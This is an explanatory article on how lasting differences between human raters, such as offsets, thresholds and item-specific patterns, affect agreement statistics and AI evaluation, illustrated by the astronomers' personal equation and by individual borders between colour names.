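# Stable differences between human raters and how to model them in annotation

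## How raters differ and what that does to agreement

Raters, or annotators, are people who assign labels or scores to items such as photographs, medical cases or chatbot answers. AI developers use these judgements to train and test their systems, and researchers in medicine, psychology and education have long relied on similar ones. Two raters who see the same item often disagree. Some of this disagreement is momentary and comes from a slip or a close call, but some comes from lasting differences between the raters. For example, one rater may be consistently harsher than another, or react strongly to a feature that the other hardly notices. Because lasting differences follow a pattern, analysts can estimate them and sometimes subtract them.

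Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 online comments as harmful or harmless. They would rank the comments identically from mildest to worst, and neither makes mistakes, but one starts marking comments as harmful at a milder point in the ranking. As a result, they give different labels to about 340 comments. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement on labels, is 0.32 for this pair, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Someone who saw only that number could easily conclude that the raters were careless.

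### The parts of a score

A simple model of a rater's score adds up five parts:

score = overall mean + item quality + rater offset + rater-by-item pattern + occasion noise

*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) uses the same five terms for repeated measurements of any kind, from muscular strength to ratings of pain. Suppose that raters score chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and that the overall mean is 4. One answer is a full point better than average. Its rater tends to score everything half a point lower than colleagues do. The rater also dislikes bullet points, which lowers this answer's score by another point, but happens to be in a generous mood, which adds 0.3. The sum is 4 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 3.8, and the rater records a 4.

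A rater's offset is the constant amount by which their scores lie above or below other people's scores for the same items. On a quality scale, an offset towards low scores is called severity and an offset towards high scores is called leniency.

The dislike of bullet points is a rater-by-item pattern, a lasting difference that depends on the kind of item and so can't be described by a single offset. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries, after once missing an important diagnosis in a farmer. The generous mood is occasion noise, variation in one rater's answers to the same item at different times. Occasion noise also occurs when the same doctor is running late and hurriedly tells the next patient that the pain is a strained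 muscle.

Raters also differ in slope, which is how far a rater's score moves when item quality changes by one unit. A rater with a slope of 0.5 puts one point between two answers that a colleague with a slope of 1 places two points apart. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) discusses a closely related habit, centrality, such as using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. The five-part model has no separate term for slope. A rater who compresses the scale scores good items too low and bad items too high, so the effect ends up in the rater-by-item pattern unless the analyst adds a term that multiplies item quality by a number for each rater.

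When raters give labels instead of scores, the relevant quantity is the threshold, the point on an underlying continuum at which a rater switches from one label to the next. With only two labels, a difference in threshold can't be distinguished from an offset. A rater who perceives every comment as one unit more harmful than a colleague does will mark the same comments as a rater who perceives them as the colleague does but has a threshold one unit lower. With more than two labels, each rater has several thresholds. A rater whose thresholds all shift together is severe or lenient, while one whose thresholds are further apart shows centrality, because the middle labels cover more of the continuum.

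Many readers will know these parts under other names. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "system noise" for all the unwanted variability among judges who ought to be interchangeable. In a sentencing study from the book, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* summary, the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years. The book splits system noise into level noise, which is the spread of rater offsets, and pattern noise. Its pattern noise is broader than the rater-by-item pattern in the model, because it also includes occasion noise; the lasting part alone is "stable pattern noise". The parts add up as squares, as *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, set out:

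system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, explains the terms with baseball umpires. One umpire calls more close pitches strikes than another (level noise). One calls a close fastball a strike and a close curveball a ball, while a colleague does the opposite (pattern noise). An umpire who sees the same pitch twice may also call it differently the second time.

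Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein hold that noise is "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions". If that is true of AI labels, simple corrections will have limited effect, because an offset adjusts each rater by a single number and a rater's pattern may take many numbers to describe. The balance surely varies from task to task, so it has to be measured. Doherty and colleagues object to calling a stable pattern noise at all, because it often reflects an honest difference of opinion.

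### Does the difference last?

If every rater scores every item only once, the rater-by-item pattern can't be separated from occasion noise. A surprising score may reflect the rater's stable view of the item or their state that day, and Liljequist and colleagues merge the two terms into one. Separating them requires the same rater to score the same item again later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) places this test within Klaus Krippendorff's division of reliability into stability (a rater agrees with their own earlier answers), reproducibility (raters agree with one another) and accuracy (raters agree with a given standard). Poor stability damages the other two. Retesting takes time and money, and Krippendorff warned that it can make ratings worse, because raters tire and relax their standards as the work goes on.

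Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases at different times. The surgeons reversed at least 10% of their answers on 17 of the cases. The share was 20–29% on eight cases and more than 40% on one.

Instability of this size limits how much raters can agree. Suppose all surgeons were identical and each reversed a quarter of their answers on a retest for no lasting reason. Two different surgeons would then also disagree on a quarter of the cases, because comparing two of them would be the same as comparing one of them on two days. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each relabelled 60 images after five months, and the results suggested that some of the spread between annotators would remain even if they were identical.

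Other raters agree with themselves more than they agree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, but agreement between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form on Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa adjusts for chance. "Within one point" is a generous standard on a five-point scale, but the contrast still suggests that the annotators had different and fairly settled ideas of what makes two texts alike.

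People can recognise their own patterns of judgement. Doherty and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 accounting students judged 160 hypothetical job offers, and the researchers calculated how much weight each student gave to each feature of a job. Eleven students returned for a second session, and seven of them picked out their own weights from the 40 sets.

A rater may also be more stable on one step of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert repeatedly divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name each segment's function, at intervals of months. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places each time but named the functions differently. The study covers only one expert and three texts, so it is little more than a reason for caution about reporting a single stability figure for a task with several steps.

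We can work out how much of the disagreement between raters lasts by comparing two correlations. Suppose item quality has a variance of 1.0, the rater-by-item pattern 0.3 and occasion noise 0.2. One rater's first and second scores share both item quality and the pattern, so over many items they correlate at 1.3/1.5 = 0.87. Two different raters' scores share only item quality, so they correlate at 1.0/1.5 = 0.67. The gap comes from the pattern, because if the whole 0.5 were occasion noise, both correlations would be 0.67. Offsets affect neither figure, since adding a constant to a rater's scores doesn't change a correlation.

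Social judgment theory, a school of psychology that models judgements as weighted sums of cues, also has an equation for the ceiling on agreement. In Doherty and colleagues' version, the correlation between two people's judgements is roughly G × R₁ × R₂. R₁ and R₂ are how consistently each person follows their own weighting of the cues, and G is how closely the judgements produced by the two weightings match. In a 1976 study, 16 insurance managers judged 200 job applicants from case files, and their consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Judgements by the least and most consistent managers would correlate at only about 0.3 even if their weightings matched perfectly. Some managers may have been more consistent than these numbers suggest, if they used the cues in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture.

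An easier test for offsets, which needs no repeated items, is to split the items at random into two halves, compute each rater's mean score on each half, and correlate the two sets of means across raters. If offsets and the remaining noise in a single score each have a variance of 0.5, and all raters score the same 20 items in each half, the expected correlation is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/20) = 0.95. Without lasting offsets it would be close to zero. If every rater gets different items, differences between the items add noise to the raters' means, and with an item variance of 1.0 the correlation falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5/20) = 0.87.

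A rater's mood that day can affect both halves of a single session, so a high correlation between them may reflect an offset that is gone by the following week. A stricter test of stability is to correlate raters' means from one session with their means from a later one.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) estimated several of these parts at once. Four annotators judged how one sentence relates to another for 500 sentence pairs, then reviewed the pooled labels and explanations two months later. The log-odds that an annotator's label departed from the consensus had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between trials. Differences between items therefore mattered most, but an annotator one standard deviation above the average still had about 35% higher odds of departing from the consensus. The 0.30 is a rough estimate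 because it is based on only four people.

### Thresholds and kappa

Kappa compares the observed share of agreement, Po, with the share to expect by chance, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two raters kept their overall rates of marking but marked items at random. For the two readers of online comments, suppose harmfulness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rater A marks everything above 0, rater B marks everything above 1, and neither makes random errors. A then marks 50% of the comments and B marks 15.9%. They disagree only on the comments between 0 and 1, which are 34.1% of the total, and agree on the other 65.9%. By chance they would both mark 0.5 × 0.159 = 7.9% of the comments and both leave 0.5 × 0.841 = 42.1% unmarked, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.659 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.32.

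No two raters with these marking rates could reach a higher kappa, because A already marks every comment that B marks. Asking both to concentrate harder would not change kappa, but lowering B's threshold to 0 would raise it to 1.

Agreement also depends on the items. When the same two raters, with unchanged thresholds, label comments that cluster in the disputed zone (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5), they agree on only 31.7% of them and kappa is 0.07. When the comments have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the raters agree on 80.3% and kappa is 0.62. A team that filters out the easy items before labelling should therefore expect its kappa to drop.

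*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a case close to the example. A new annotator joined for the third round and marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If the items fall on a normally distributed continuum, these rates put the newcomer's threshold about one standard deviation below the other two. Agreement between the newcomer and the others was 0.08 and 0.11 on AC1, a relative of kappa that estimates chance agreement differently. Different thresholds can't fully explain the low agreement. At those marking rates, three raters who ranked the items identically and made no random errors would all give the same label to 58% of the items, but agreement in that round was 39%. Unless occasion noise was very large, the newcomer probably also ranked some items differently.

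Lopsided ratings can also lower chance-corrected agreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed scores for AI-written summaries, where most raters gave the top mark of 7 very freely. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, yet weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.50. When raters choose the same mark so often, chance agreement is high, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

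### Consistency and absolute agreement

For numerical scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from the items. It has two main versions. Absolute agreement treats the spread of offsets as unwanted variance, and consistency leaves it out:

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + offset variance + residual variance)

consistency = item variance / (item variance + residual variance)

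The residual is the rater-by-item pattern plus occasion noise. If the item variance is 1.0 and the offset and residual variances are each 0.5, consistency is 1.0/1.5 = 0.67 and absolute agreement is 1.0/2.0 = 0.50.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both the absolute and consistency values. Nearly equal values suggest that the offsets are small, while a consistency value well above the absolute one suggests that they are not. Their formulas assume a fully crossed design, in which every rater rates every item. An analysis of variance then gives one mean square for raters and one for error. Subtracting the error mean square from the rater mean square and dividing by the number of items, n, gives approximately the offset variance. Dividing the rater mean square by the error mean square gives a test for offsets. The expected ratio is about 1 + n × (offset variance / residual variance),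 which is 21 with the variances above and 20 items, and about 1 with no offsets. With thousands of items, the test will detect even trivial offsets, so the estimated variance is a better guide to whether they matter.

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of two researchers who select photographs by their average ratings. The one who wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces needs only consistency, while the one who wants all faces above a fixed score needs absolute agreement. Cronbach's alpha, another common measure of reliability, reflects only consistency, so it can be high even when there are large offsets between raters. For chatbots, ranking ten answers that one panel has scored requires consistency. A rule that a model may be released only if its mean safety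 score exceeds 6 requires absolute agreement, and so does any comparison between answers that different people scored.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, rank correlations between annotators were 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning, while the corresponding alphas were 0.61 and 0.33. Constant offsets between annotators may explain the gap, because they lower alpha but not rank correlation, although the two statistics also differ in other ways.

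### What averaging removes

Averaging over raters is the standard remedy for disagreement, and it works very well with many raters. In the insurance study, the average of the 16 managers had a consistency of 0.74, higher than that of any single manager. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a larger case, in which individual raters' beauty ratings for a standard set of images correlated at only 0.40 on average. When the researchers split the raters into random halves and averaged each half's ratings for every image, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.976. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the correlation between single raters, about 60 raters in each half are enough to raise the correlation from 0.40 to 0.976. The higher figure measures the reliability of the averages and is not evidence that individual raters agreed.

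Evaluations of AI systems may have far fewer raters. In the dataset of summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used, 15 people did all the rating, and many summaries had a score from only one of them.

Suppose three raters score system A, three other raters score system B, and raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average offset of three raters then has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.29 = 0.41 points. The average scores of two equally good systems will therefore differ by more than 0.41 points about one time in three, from offsets alone. Scoring more items does not reduce this difference, because each rater's offset is the same on every item.

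Analysts can easily be overconfident about a difference between two systems. Suppose each system has 1,000 ratings and any one rater's scores have a standard deviation of about one point. An analyst who treats all the ratings as independent will estimate the standard error of the difference at about 0.05 points, roughly an eighth of its real size. A difference of 0.3 points will then look like six standard errors when it is less than one.

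Adding raters helps only slowly. Ten per system reduce the 0.41 to 0.22, and reaching 0.10 takes fifty. Having the same raters score both systems requires far fewer raters, because each rater's offset is then in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Rater-by-item patterns average out over many items if a rater's tastes are unrelated to which system wrote an answer. But if one system often uses bullet points and a rater dislikes them, the rater will penalize most of that system's answers, and neither adding items nor having the same raters score every system removes the penalty. A larger panel dilutes any one rater's taste, but the panel's average taste still affects the scores.

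Differences between raters affect published benchmarks. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* split the noise in the human labels of two commonsense reasoning tests into level noise and pattern noise. Both tests had enough noise to change the estimated performance of people and of ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

When one panel cannot score everything, analysts can estimate each rater's offset and subtract it, for instance by maximum likelihood or with a many-facet Rasch model. Both methods need linkage, which is enough overlap in the items raters score to place all their offsets on one scale. If three raters score only system A and three others score only system B, there is no linkage, and a higher average for A could mean either that A is better or that its raters were more lenient.

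## Star timings: correcting astronomers for their personal equation

The first well-documented case of measuring a lasting difference between observers and subtracting it comes from astronomy. Until well into the nineteenth century, astronomers timed stars by watching them cross a wire in a telescope, and two trained observers could differ by a second or more on the same stars. Astronomers called this difference the personal equation (Schaffer, 1988, *Astronomers Mark Time*). In annotation terms, it is a rater offset, with stars as the items and seconds as the scale.

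### Timing by eye and ear

The transit telescope at Greenwich pointed along the meridian, the north-south line. As the Earth turned, each star drifted across the field of view and passed five vertical wires, the middle one marking the meridian. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes how an observer timed the crossing by "eye and ear". The observer read the clock as the star approached a wire, then counted the clock's one-second beats while watching the star. The observer noted how far the star was from the wire at the last beat before the crossing and at the first beat after it. If the star was three units short of the wire at beat 41 and seven units past it at beat 42, it crossed at 41.3 seconds. The observer repeated this at each wire, about 40 seconds apart, and averaged the five readings.

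Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed that this method was precise to about a tenth of a second, so an error of 0.8 seconds was eight times what he thought it allowed. Greenwich set its clock by these timings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. Because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, an error of that size shifts a longitude estimate by 12 arcseconds, or about 370 metres at the equator. Few navigators of the time could fix a ship's position that closely.

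### Maskelyne and Kinnebrook

In January 1796 Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, for recording transits about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. He called Kinnebrook diligent and useful in other respects, but thought he had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own" and would probably never get over it. Maskelyne assumed his own timings were right. Mollon and Perkins point out that no external measure of either man's accuracy exists.

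Maskelyne admitted that the error had gone on for a considerable time before he noticed it. A constant offset is hard to notice in one observer's readings, because someone who is 0.8 seconds late at every wire still records the correct intervals between the wires.

Random errors do show up in those intervals, and Mollon and Perkins used them to compare the two men. The median standard deviation of the intervals was 0.269 seconds for Maskelyne in May 1794. For Kinnebrook it was 0.353 seconds in October 1794 and 0.461 a year later. If the errors at the five wires were independent, the average of five readings had a random error of roughly 0.09 seconds for Maskelyne and 0.15 for Kinnebrook in October 1795. The first figure fits Maskelyne's belief that observations were accurate to a tenth of a second. Both are far too small to explain a lasting gap of 0.8 seconds.

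Subtracting 0.8 seconds from Kinnebrook's timings would therefore have removed the gap but left them noisier than Maskelyne's. By the autumn of 1795 he was also rounding most of his readings and seldom estimated tenths of a second. Mollon and Perkins conclude that his judgements were not simply displaced in time, and suggest that he remembered the clock's beat as coinciding with the star's arrival at the wire.

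Kinnebrook may also have lost his post for other reasons. Maskelyne had been pressing him to marry a friend's niece, and dismissed him within a fortnight of Kinnebrook writing that he had declined. Kinnebrook's side of the story resurfaced only in 1985, so textbook accounts relied entirely on Maskelyne's version, as Christopher Green (2025) noted when announcing a new article, *A Vitious Way of Observing*. Mollon and Perkins still think the official reason for the dismissal was sound.

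### Bessel's comparisons

Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, who directed the observatory at Königsberg in Prussia, learned of the case from an 1816 article on the history of Greenwich. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes at length from his letters and reports, which show how his view changed. In January 1819 he thought observers could train themselves out of such an error, and wrote that he had taken great pains to do so. By early 1821 he had compared himself with a visiting astronomer, Henrik Johan Walbeck, who timed stars 1.041 seconds later on average. Bessel put the uncertainty of this figure at a few hundredths of a second.

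Bessel also noticed, as Maskelyne had not, that Kinnebrook kept recording late times at Greenwich even though he must have wanted to record earlier ones, which would have been closer to what everyone took to be correct. Bessel concluded that two observers can have an "involuntary constant difference" far larger than their random errors.

The correction is a single subtraction. Suppose Walbeck times another star at 32.50 seconds past the minute. Subtracting 1.04 gives 31.46, which is what Bessel would have recorded, apart from random error. The two men's timings can now go into the same series. But 31.46 may still be wrong, because at least three situations would have produced exactly the same records:

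| Bessel's error | Walbeck's error | True time | Bessel records | Walbeck records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.04 s late | 31.46 | 31.46 | 32.50 |
| 0.52 s early | 0.52 s late | 31.98 | 31.46 | 32.50 |
| 1.04 s early | none | 32.50 | 31.46 | 32.50 |

Comparing more stars would make the 1.04-second estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help to choose between the rows, because the records would be the same if the true times were different and both astronomers' errors changed to compensate. The correction therefore only puts Walbeck's times on Bessel's scale, which may itself be wrong.

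Bessel could also calculate the difference between two astronomers without comparing them directly. In May 1823 he wrote to Wilhelm Struve, an astronomer at Dorpat (now Tartu, in Estonia), who timed stars 0.22 seconds earlier than Walbeck. Bessel now put Walbeck 1.02 seconds later than himself, so Struve had to be 1.02 − 0.22 = 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. Another astronomer, Friedrich Argelander, was 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, so he should have been 0.42 seconds later than Struve. Bessel expected Argelander's upcoming trip to Dorpat to confirm this.

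This is an early use of linkage. Walbeck had been compared with both Bessel and Struve, so his timings connected theirs. But each link adds uncertainty, and the sum of the two differences is valid only if Walbeck's habits were the same in both comparisons.

On this scale, the other three observers were within 0.42 seconds of one another, and all were at least 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. In a letter to Struve that July, Bessel wrote that he was certainly not observing correctly, but that at least two of the other three were not either, since they disagreed with each other. Each observer had an equal claim to being right, and he concluded that nobody could rely on absolute times.

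### A difference that drifts

A second problem is that the difference between two observers can change over time. In the same letter, Bessel told Struve, "We vary among ourselves", and predicted that the two of them would differ by 1.2 seconds within a couple of years unless the gap had already peaked. He compared this with what had happened to Maskelyne and Kinnebrook. If a difference grows from 0.80 to 1.2 seconds, a correction measured at the start will be off by 0.4 seconds at the end, in the same direction for every star.

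Half a century later, American surveyors were still treating the personal equation as fixed. An observer at each of two places timed the same stars, and the difference between their clock times gave the difference in longitude. Any difference in how the two observers timed the stars therefore became an error in the longitude. *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* (Rogers, 1869) reports that it was customary to assume this difference stayed the same throughout a series of observations, even if the observers were compared only weeks later.

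William Rogers, who directed the observatory at Alfred University in New York, tested the assumption with about 8,000 timings of artificial stars by himself and two colleagues. The difference between Rogers and his colleague Edward Tomlinson averaged 0.18 seconds on eleven days in November 1867 and 0.08 seconds in June 1868. Each value was typically based on about 80 timings per observer, and Rogers put the probable error from observing and reading at less than 0.01 seconds, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

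Subtracting the difference measured in November from the June timings would have made them slightly worse. The correction would have overshot by 0.10 seconds, whereas the uncorrected error was only 0.08 seconds.

Rogers looked for causes and was surprised that extreme tiredness made hardly any difference. Hunger shifted his timings by about 0.03 seconds. Moving from a room at 38°F to temperatures just below zero barely affected him, but it changed Tomlinson's error by 0.07 seconds and that of the third observer, Herbert Babcock, by 0.11. The last two figures come from one day's trials, so they are weak evidence about cold in general.

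Rogers's error changed after he saw his first results. It was 0.118 seconds on 19 November, he read the results on 21 November, and by 25 November it was 0.025 seconds in the opposite direction. He suspected that observers who know their error tend to reduce it, and thought it might be better not to tell them. A small error that varies is harder to correct than a large constant one, which can simply be subtracted.

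Rogers admitted that his expectations might have influenced the result. Practice could also have affected it, as these were the first days of an unfamiliar task. Tomlinson's error rose from 0.096 to 0.213 seconds between 19 and 29 November, so people's timings were unstable in that period.

The difference between the two men also depended on the star. That November it was 0.23 seconds for the largest artificial star and about 0.15 seconds for the smaller ones. The largest star also came first in each sequence, so its position may have mattered more than its size. Rogers found no clear sign of the same effect with real stars. If the effect was real, it was a rater-by-item interaction.

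### What the remedies could fix

The easiest remedy was to avoid mixing observers. As the astronomer Bernhard Nicolai explained to Bessel in 1821, if one person is late by the same amount on every star, and on the Sun and Moon too, the relative positions still come out right. Errors arise when a second observer takes over in the middle of a series. Hoffmann argues that simple precautions like this are why Bessel's discovery did not at first lead to constant checks on observers. He identified twelve measurements of observer differences between 1823 and 1832, and only four of them were part of regular astronomical work.

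Training had a poor record of removing the personal equation. Bessel had worked hard to rid himself of the error, but his timings still differed from Walbeck's by more than a second. Even if training had succeeded, an assistant who learned to match a colleague's timings would also have learned the colleague's error.

Exchanging observers works better, and it doesn't require knowing the size of the difference between them. Suppose two observers timing stars for a longitude survey swap stations halfway through. If one records stars later than the other by d, the first half gives the true longitude difference plus d and the second half gives it minus d, so d cancels in the average. Rogers and Tomlinson used a version of this on real stars, in which one timed the first four wires and the other the last four, and then they changed places.

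An exchange removes the error only if d stays the same. If Rogers and Tomlinson had done half of a survey in November and half in June, the average would have been off by (0.18 − 0.08)/2 = 0.05 seconds, which is less than the error in either half alone. The observers' absolute errors stay unknown, but this doesn't affect a longitude survey, which depends only on the difference between the two stations.

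In the 1850s Greenwich introduced an electric chronograph, on which the observer recorded each crossing by pressing a key. Observers no longer had to count beats or estimate fractions of a second, but they still had to judge when the star reached the wire and then press the key. The differences that Rogers measured on artificial stars all arose with observers using such a key. Fully automatic detectors, which removed this judgement, came much later.

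Astronomers could measure an observer's absolute error with artificial stars, because they knew the true time of each crossing. Rogers fixed small paper stars to steel wires on a turning cylinder. When a star's wire passed a first fixed wire, it broke an electric circuit and the chronograph marked the moment. The star reached a second fixed wire 0.77 seconds later, and the observer, watching through a small telescope, pressed a key to mark that crossing. If the two marks were 0.87 seconds apart, the observer was 0.10 seconds late.

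With this apparatus Rogers could measure each observer's absolute error, which Maskelyne and Bessel could not. On 29 November he and Tomlinson differed by 0.196 seconds. Tomlinson's error was 0.213 seconds and Rogers's was 0.017 in the same direction, so nearly all of the difference was due to Tomlinson. Rogers knew the standard value of 0.77 only to within about 0.015 seconds, but an error in that value would shift every observer's absolute error equally and leave the differences between observers unchanged.

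Rogers hoped that surveyors could time artificial stars at almost the same time as real ones, leaving little time for drift. This would work only if people made the same errors on both. The average difference between Rogers and Tomlinson was 0.093 seconds on artificial stars and 0.116 seconds on real ones. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of observers, and Rogers did not claim that it would hold for others. The comparison also tests only the difference between the two men. If both had been a further 0.05 seconds late on real stars, the two figures would have agreed just as well, and correcting their timings with the artificial stars would not have removed that extra error.

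## Colour names: where people place the border between blue and green

People with normal colour vision who speak the same language disagree about whether a turquoise towel is blue or green, and many of them give the same answer each time they are asked. In annotation terms, they differ in threshold, because they switch from "green" to "blue" at different points along the same range of colours. No fact settles which answer is correct, whereas a star crosses a wire at a definite moment even if no observer records it correctly.

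### How much people differ

In *The color lexicon of American English*, Lindsey and Brown (2014) asked 51 American English speakers to name 330 colour samples. Forder, He and Franklin (2017) report in *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* that when the participants had to choose from 11 basic colour terms, they all gave the same name to only 31% of the samples.

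Unanimity among 51 people is a very strict test. Even if everyone had identical borders, the share of unanimous names would still be about 31% if each person slipped at random on 2.3% of the samples. The location of the disagreement is better evidence, because many of the samples with low agreement lay at the borders between basic colours, whereas random slips would be spread evenly.

Forder and colleagues tested the border between blue and green by showing 33 British English speakers a green, a blue and a colour in between, 25 times each. Some participants reliably called the middle colour blue and others reliably called it green.

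Vision researchers also ask people to pick out "unique" hues, such as a green with no trace of blue or yellow. Hansen (2016) notes in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* that people's choices for this green have ranged from 490 to 555 nanometres, which overlaps with some people's pure blue at one end and other people's pure yellow at the other. Most people's choices are much closer together. In one group of 50 that Hansen describes, all the choices were between 490 and 517 nanometres, with a standard deviation of about 6. Even in that group, only 15 people chose the most popular wavelength (503), so any light that one person called pure green would have looked slightly blue or yellow to most of the others.

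A person's choice of purest green poorly predicts where they place the borders of green, so borders must be measured separately. Emery, Volbrecht and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in normal color vision. VII*, had 26 students name 36 hues, evenly spaced around a circle, using eight colour terms. The positions of the borders between neighbouring terms had an average standard deviation of 9.1 degrees across people, about a fifth of the average category width of 45 degrees.

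A person's borders also varied mostly independently of one another. Of the 28 possible pairs of borders, only the two on either side of blue-green were significantly correlated. Someone who stretched "red" far towards purple was no more likely than anyone else to stretch it towards orange. A single offset per person therefore can't describe how people name colours, and correcting all eight borders would take nearly eight numbers for each rater.

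### The psychometric function

Even one person's border is not perfectly sharp. Near it, the same person may say "green" on one showing and "blue" on the next. A psychometric function describes this by giving the probability of an answer at each point on the scale. If hue runs from 0 (clearly green) to 100 (clearly blue), a common version is:

P("green") = Φ((b − h) / σ)

Here h is the hue of the patch, b is the rater's border and σ is how gradually the rater switches from one name to the other. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so the rater gives a patch exactly at the border each name half the time. The larger σ is, the wider the range of hues that the rater sometimes calls blue and sometimes green.

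Suppose rater A's border is at 45, rater B's is at 55, and σ is 5 for both. A calls a patch at 50 green 16% of the time, and B calls it green 84% of the time. They disagree with each other on 73% of showings, while each would contradict their own earlier answer on only 27%. They almost always agree on a patch at 30. The gap between the borders is the lasting difference between the raters, and it lowers kappa as it did for the two readers of online comments. The occasion noise is described by σ.

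To estimate a border, an experimenter shows patches of several hues many times each, records how often the rater says "green" at each hue, and fits the curve. Two hues are enough for a rough estimate. If a rater calls hue 40 green on 88% of showings and hue 50 green on 21%, these shares correspond to z-scores of 1.17 and −0.81. The z-score changes by 1.98 over ten units of hue, so σ is 10/1.98 = 5.05 and the border is at 40 + 1.17 × 5.05 = 45.9. In practice, experimenters use more hues and choose the b and σ that make all the answers most probable. They often also allow for a small share of answers given regardless of colour, because otherwise a few slips on obviously blue patches would make the switch look too gradual.

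Patches near the border are by far the most informative. If σ is known to be 5, 25 answers to a patch at the border estimate b with a standard error of about 1.25 units. An answer to a patch 15 units away carries about a fortieth as much information. Adaptive tests therefore use the rater's earlier answers to choose hues close to the border. An ordinary annotation batch may have few borderline items, and a rater can label hundreds of easy ones without revealing much about their threshold.

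### Do people keep their borders?

The most direct retest is by Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*. Fifty people selected eight hues, ten times each, in two sessions 3 to 10 days apart. One of the eight was an intermediate blue-green, the study's closest measure of the border between blue and green. The rank correlation between sessions for this hue was 0.66. If the choices are roughly normally distributed, two people picked at random would keep their order from one session to the next about 74% of the time.

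For the other hues, the correlation ranged from 0.52 for blue to 0.78 for red. Blue had the lowest value mainly because people differed so little on it. The estimated variance between people was 21.6, only slightly more than the 19.0 between one person's two sessions. For green, the variances were 149.9 and 52.3, so the ranking of people could be much more stable across sessions.

*Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* (Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster, 2025) found higher correlations with a different task. Observers rated 36 hues from "very cool" to "very warm" at three levels of luminance, or light intensity. Observers' warmest hues correlated at 0.93 across luminance levels, and their coolest hues at 0.89. The two borders between warm and cool were less consistent. The correlation averaged 0.84 for the border near purple, but for the one near yellowish green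 it fell to 0.22 between the dimmest and brightest colours.

The 0.9 figures don show whether people would give similar ratings a month later, because all three luminance levels were tested in the same session. The study also left out six of the 25 observers, whose ratings showed no single warm–cool pattern. It is good evidence that most people apply their own idea of "warm" consistently to brighter and darker colours, but Bosten and Lawrance-Owen's lower correlations are a better guide to stability over time.

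Other studies disagree on whether answers vary more between people than within one person. *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* (Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues, 2025) found more variation between people, among 18 English speakers. *NICE* (Parraga and Akbarinia, 2016) found more variation within each person when people adjusted a patch until it looked midway between two named colours. The patches varied in lightness and saturation, and some had multicoloured surroundings. This may have made each person's settings less consistent, but people who label photographs face similar variety.

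None of these retests spans years, but there is some indirect evidence about longer periods. The pigments in the eye become denser with age and absorb more blue light, yet Parraga and Akbarinia report that researchers have found no significant difference in colour judgements between ages. This suggests that the visual system compensates for slow changes in the eye. It doesn't show whether the person with the greenest border at 30 still has it at 60.

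### Why the borders differ

An obvious possible reason people place the border differently is that their eyes differ. People vary in how much short-wavelength light the lens absorbs, in the macular pigment, a yellow filter over the centre of the retina, and in the light-sensitive pigments of their cones, the cells that detect colour. Such differences last. *Assessment of the Penn anomaloscope* found a correlation of 0.89 between colour matches that people with normal vision made on two different days.

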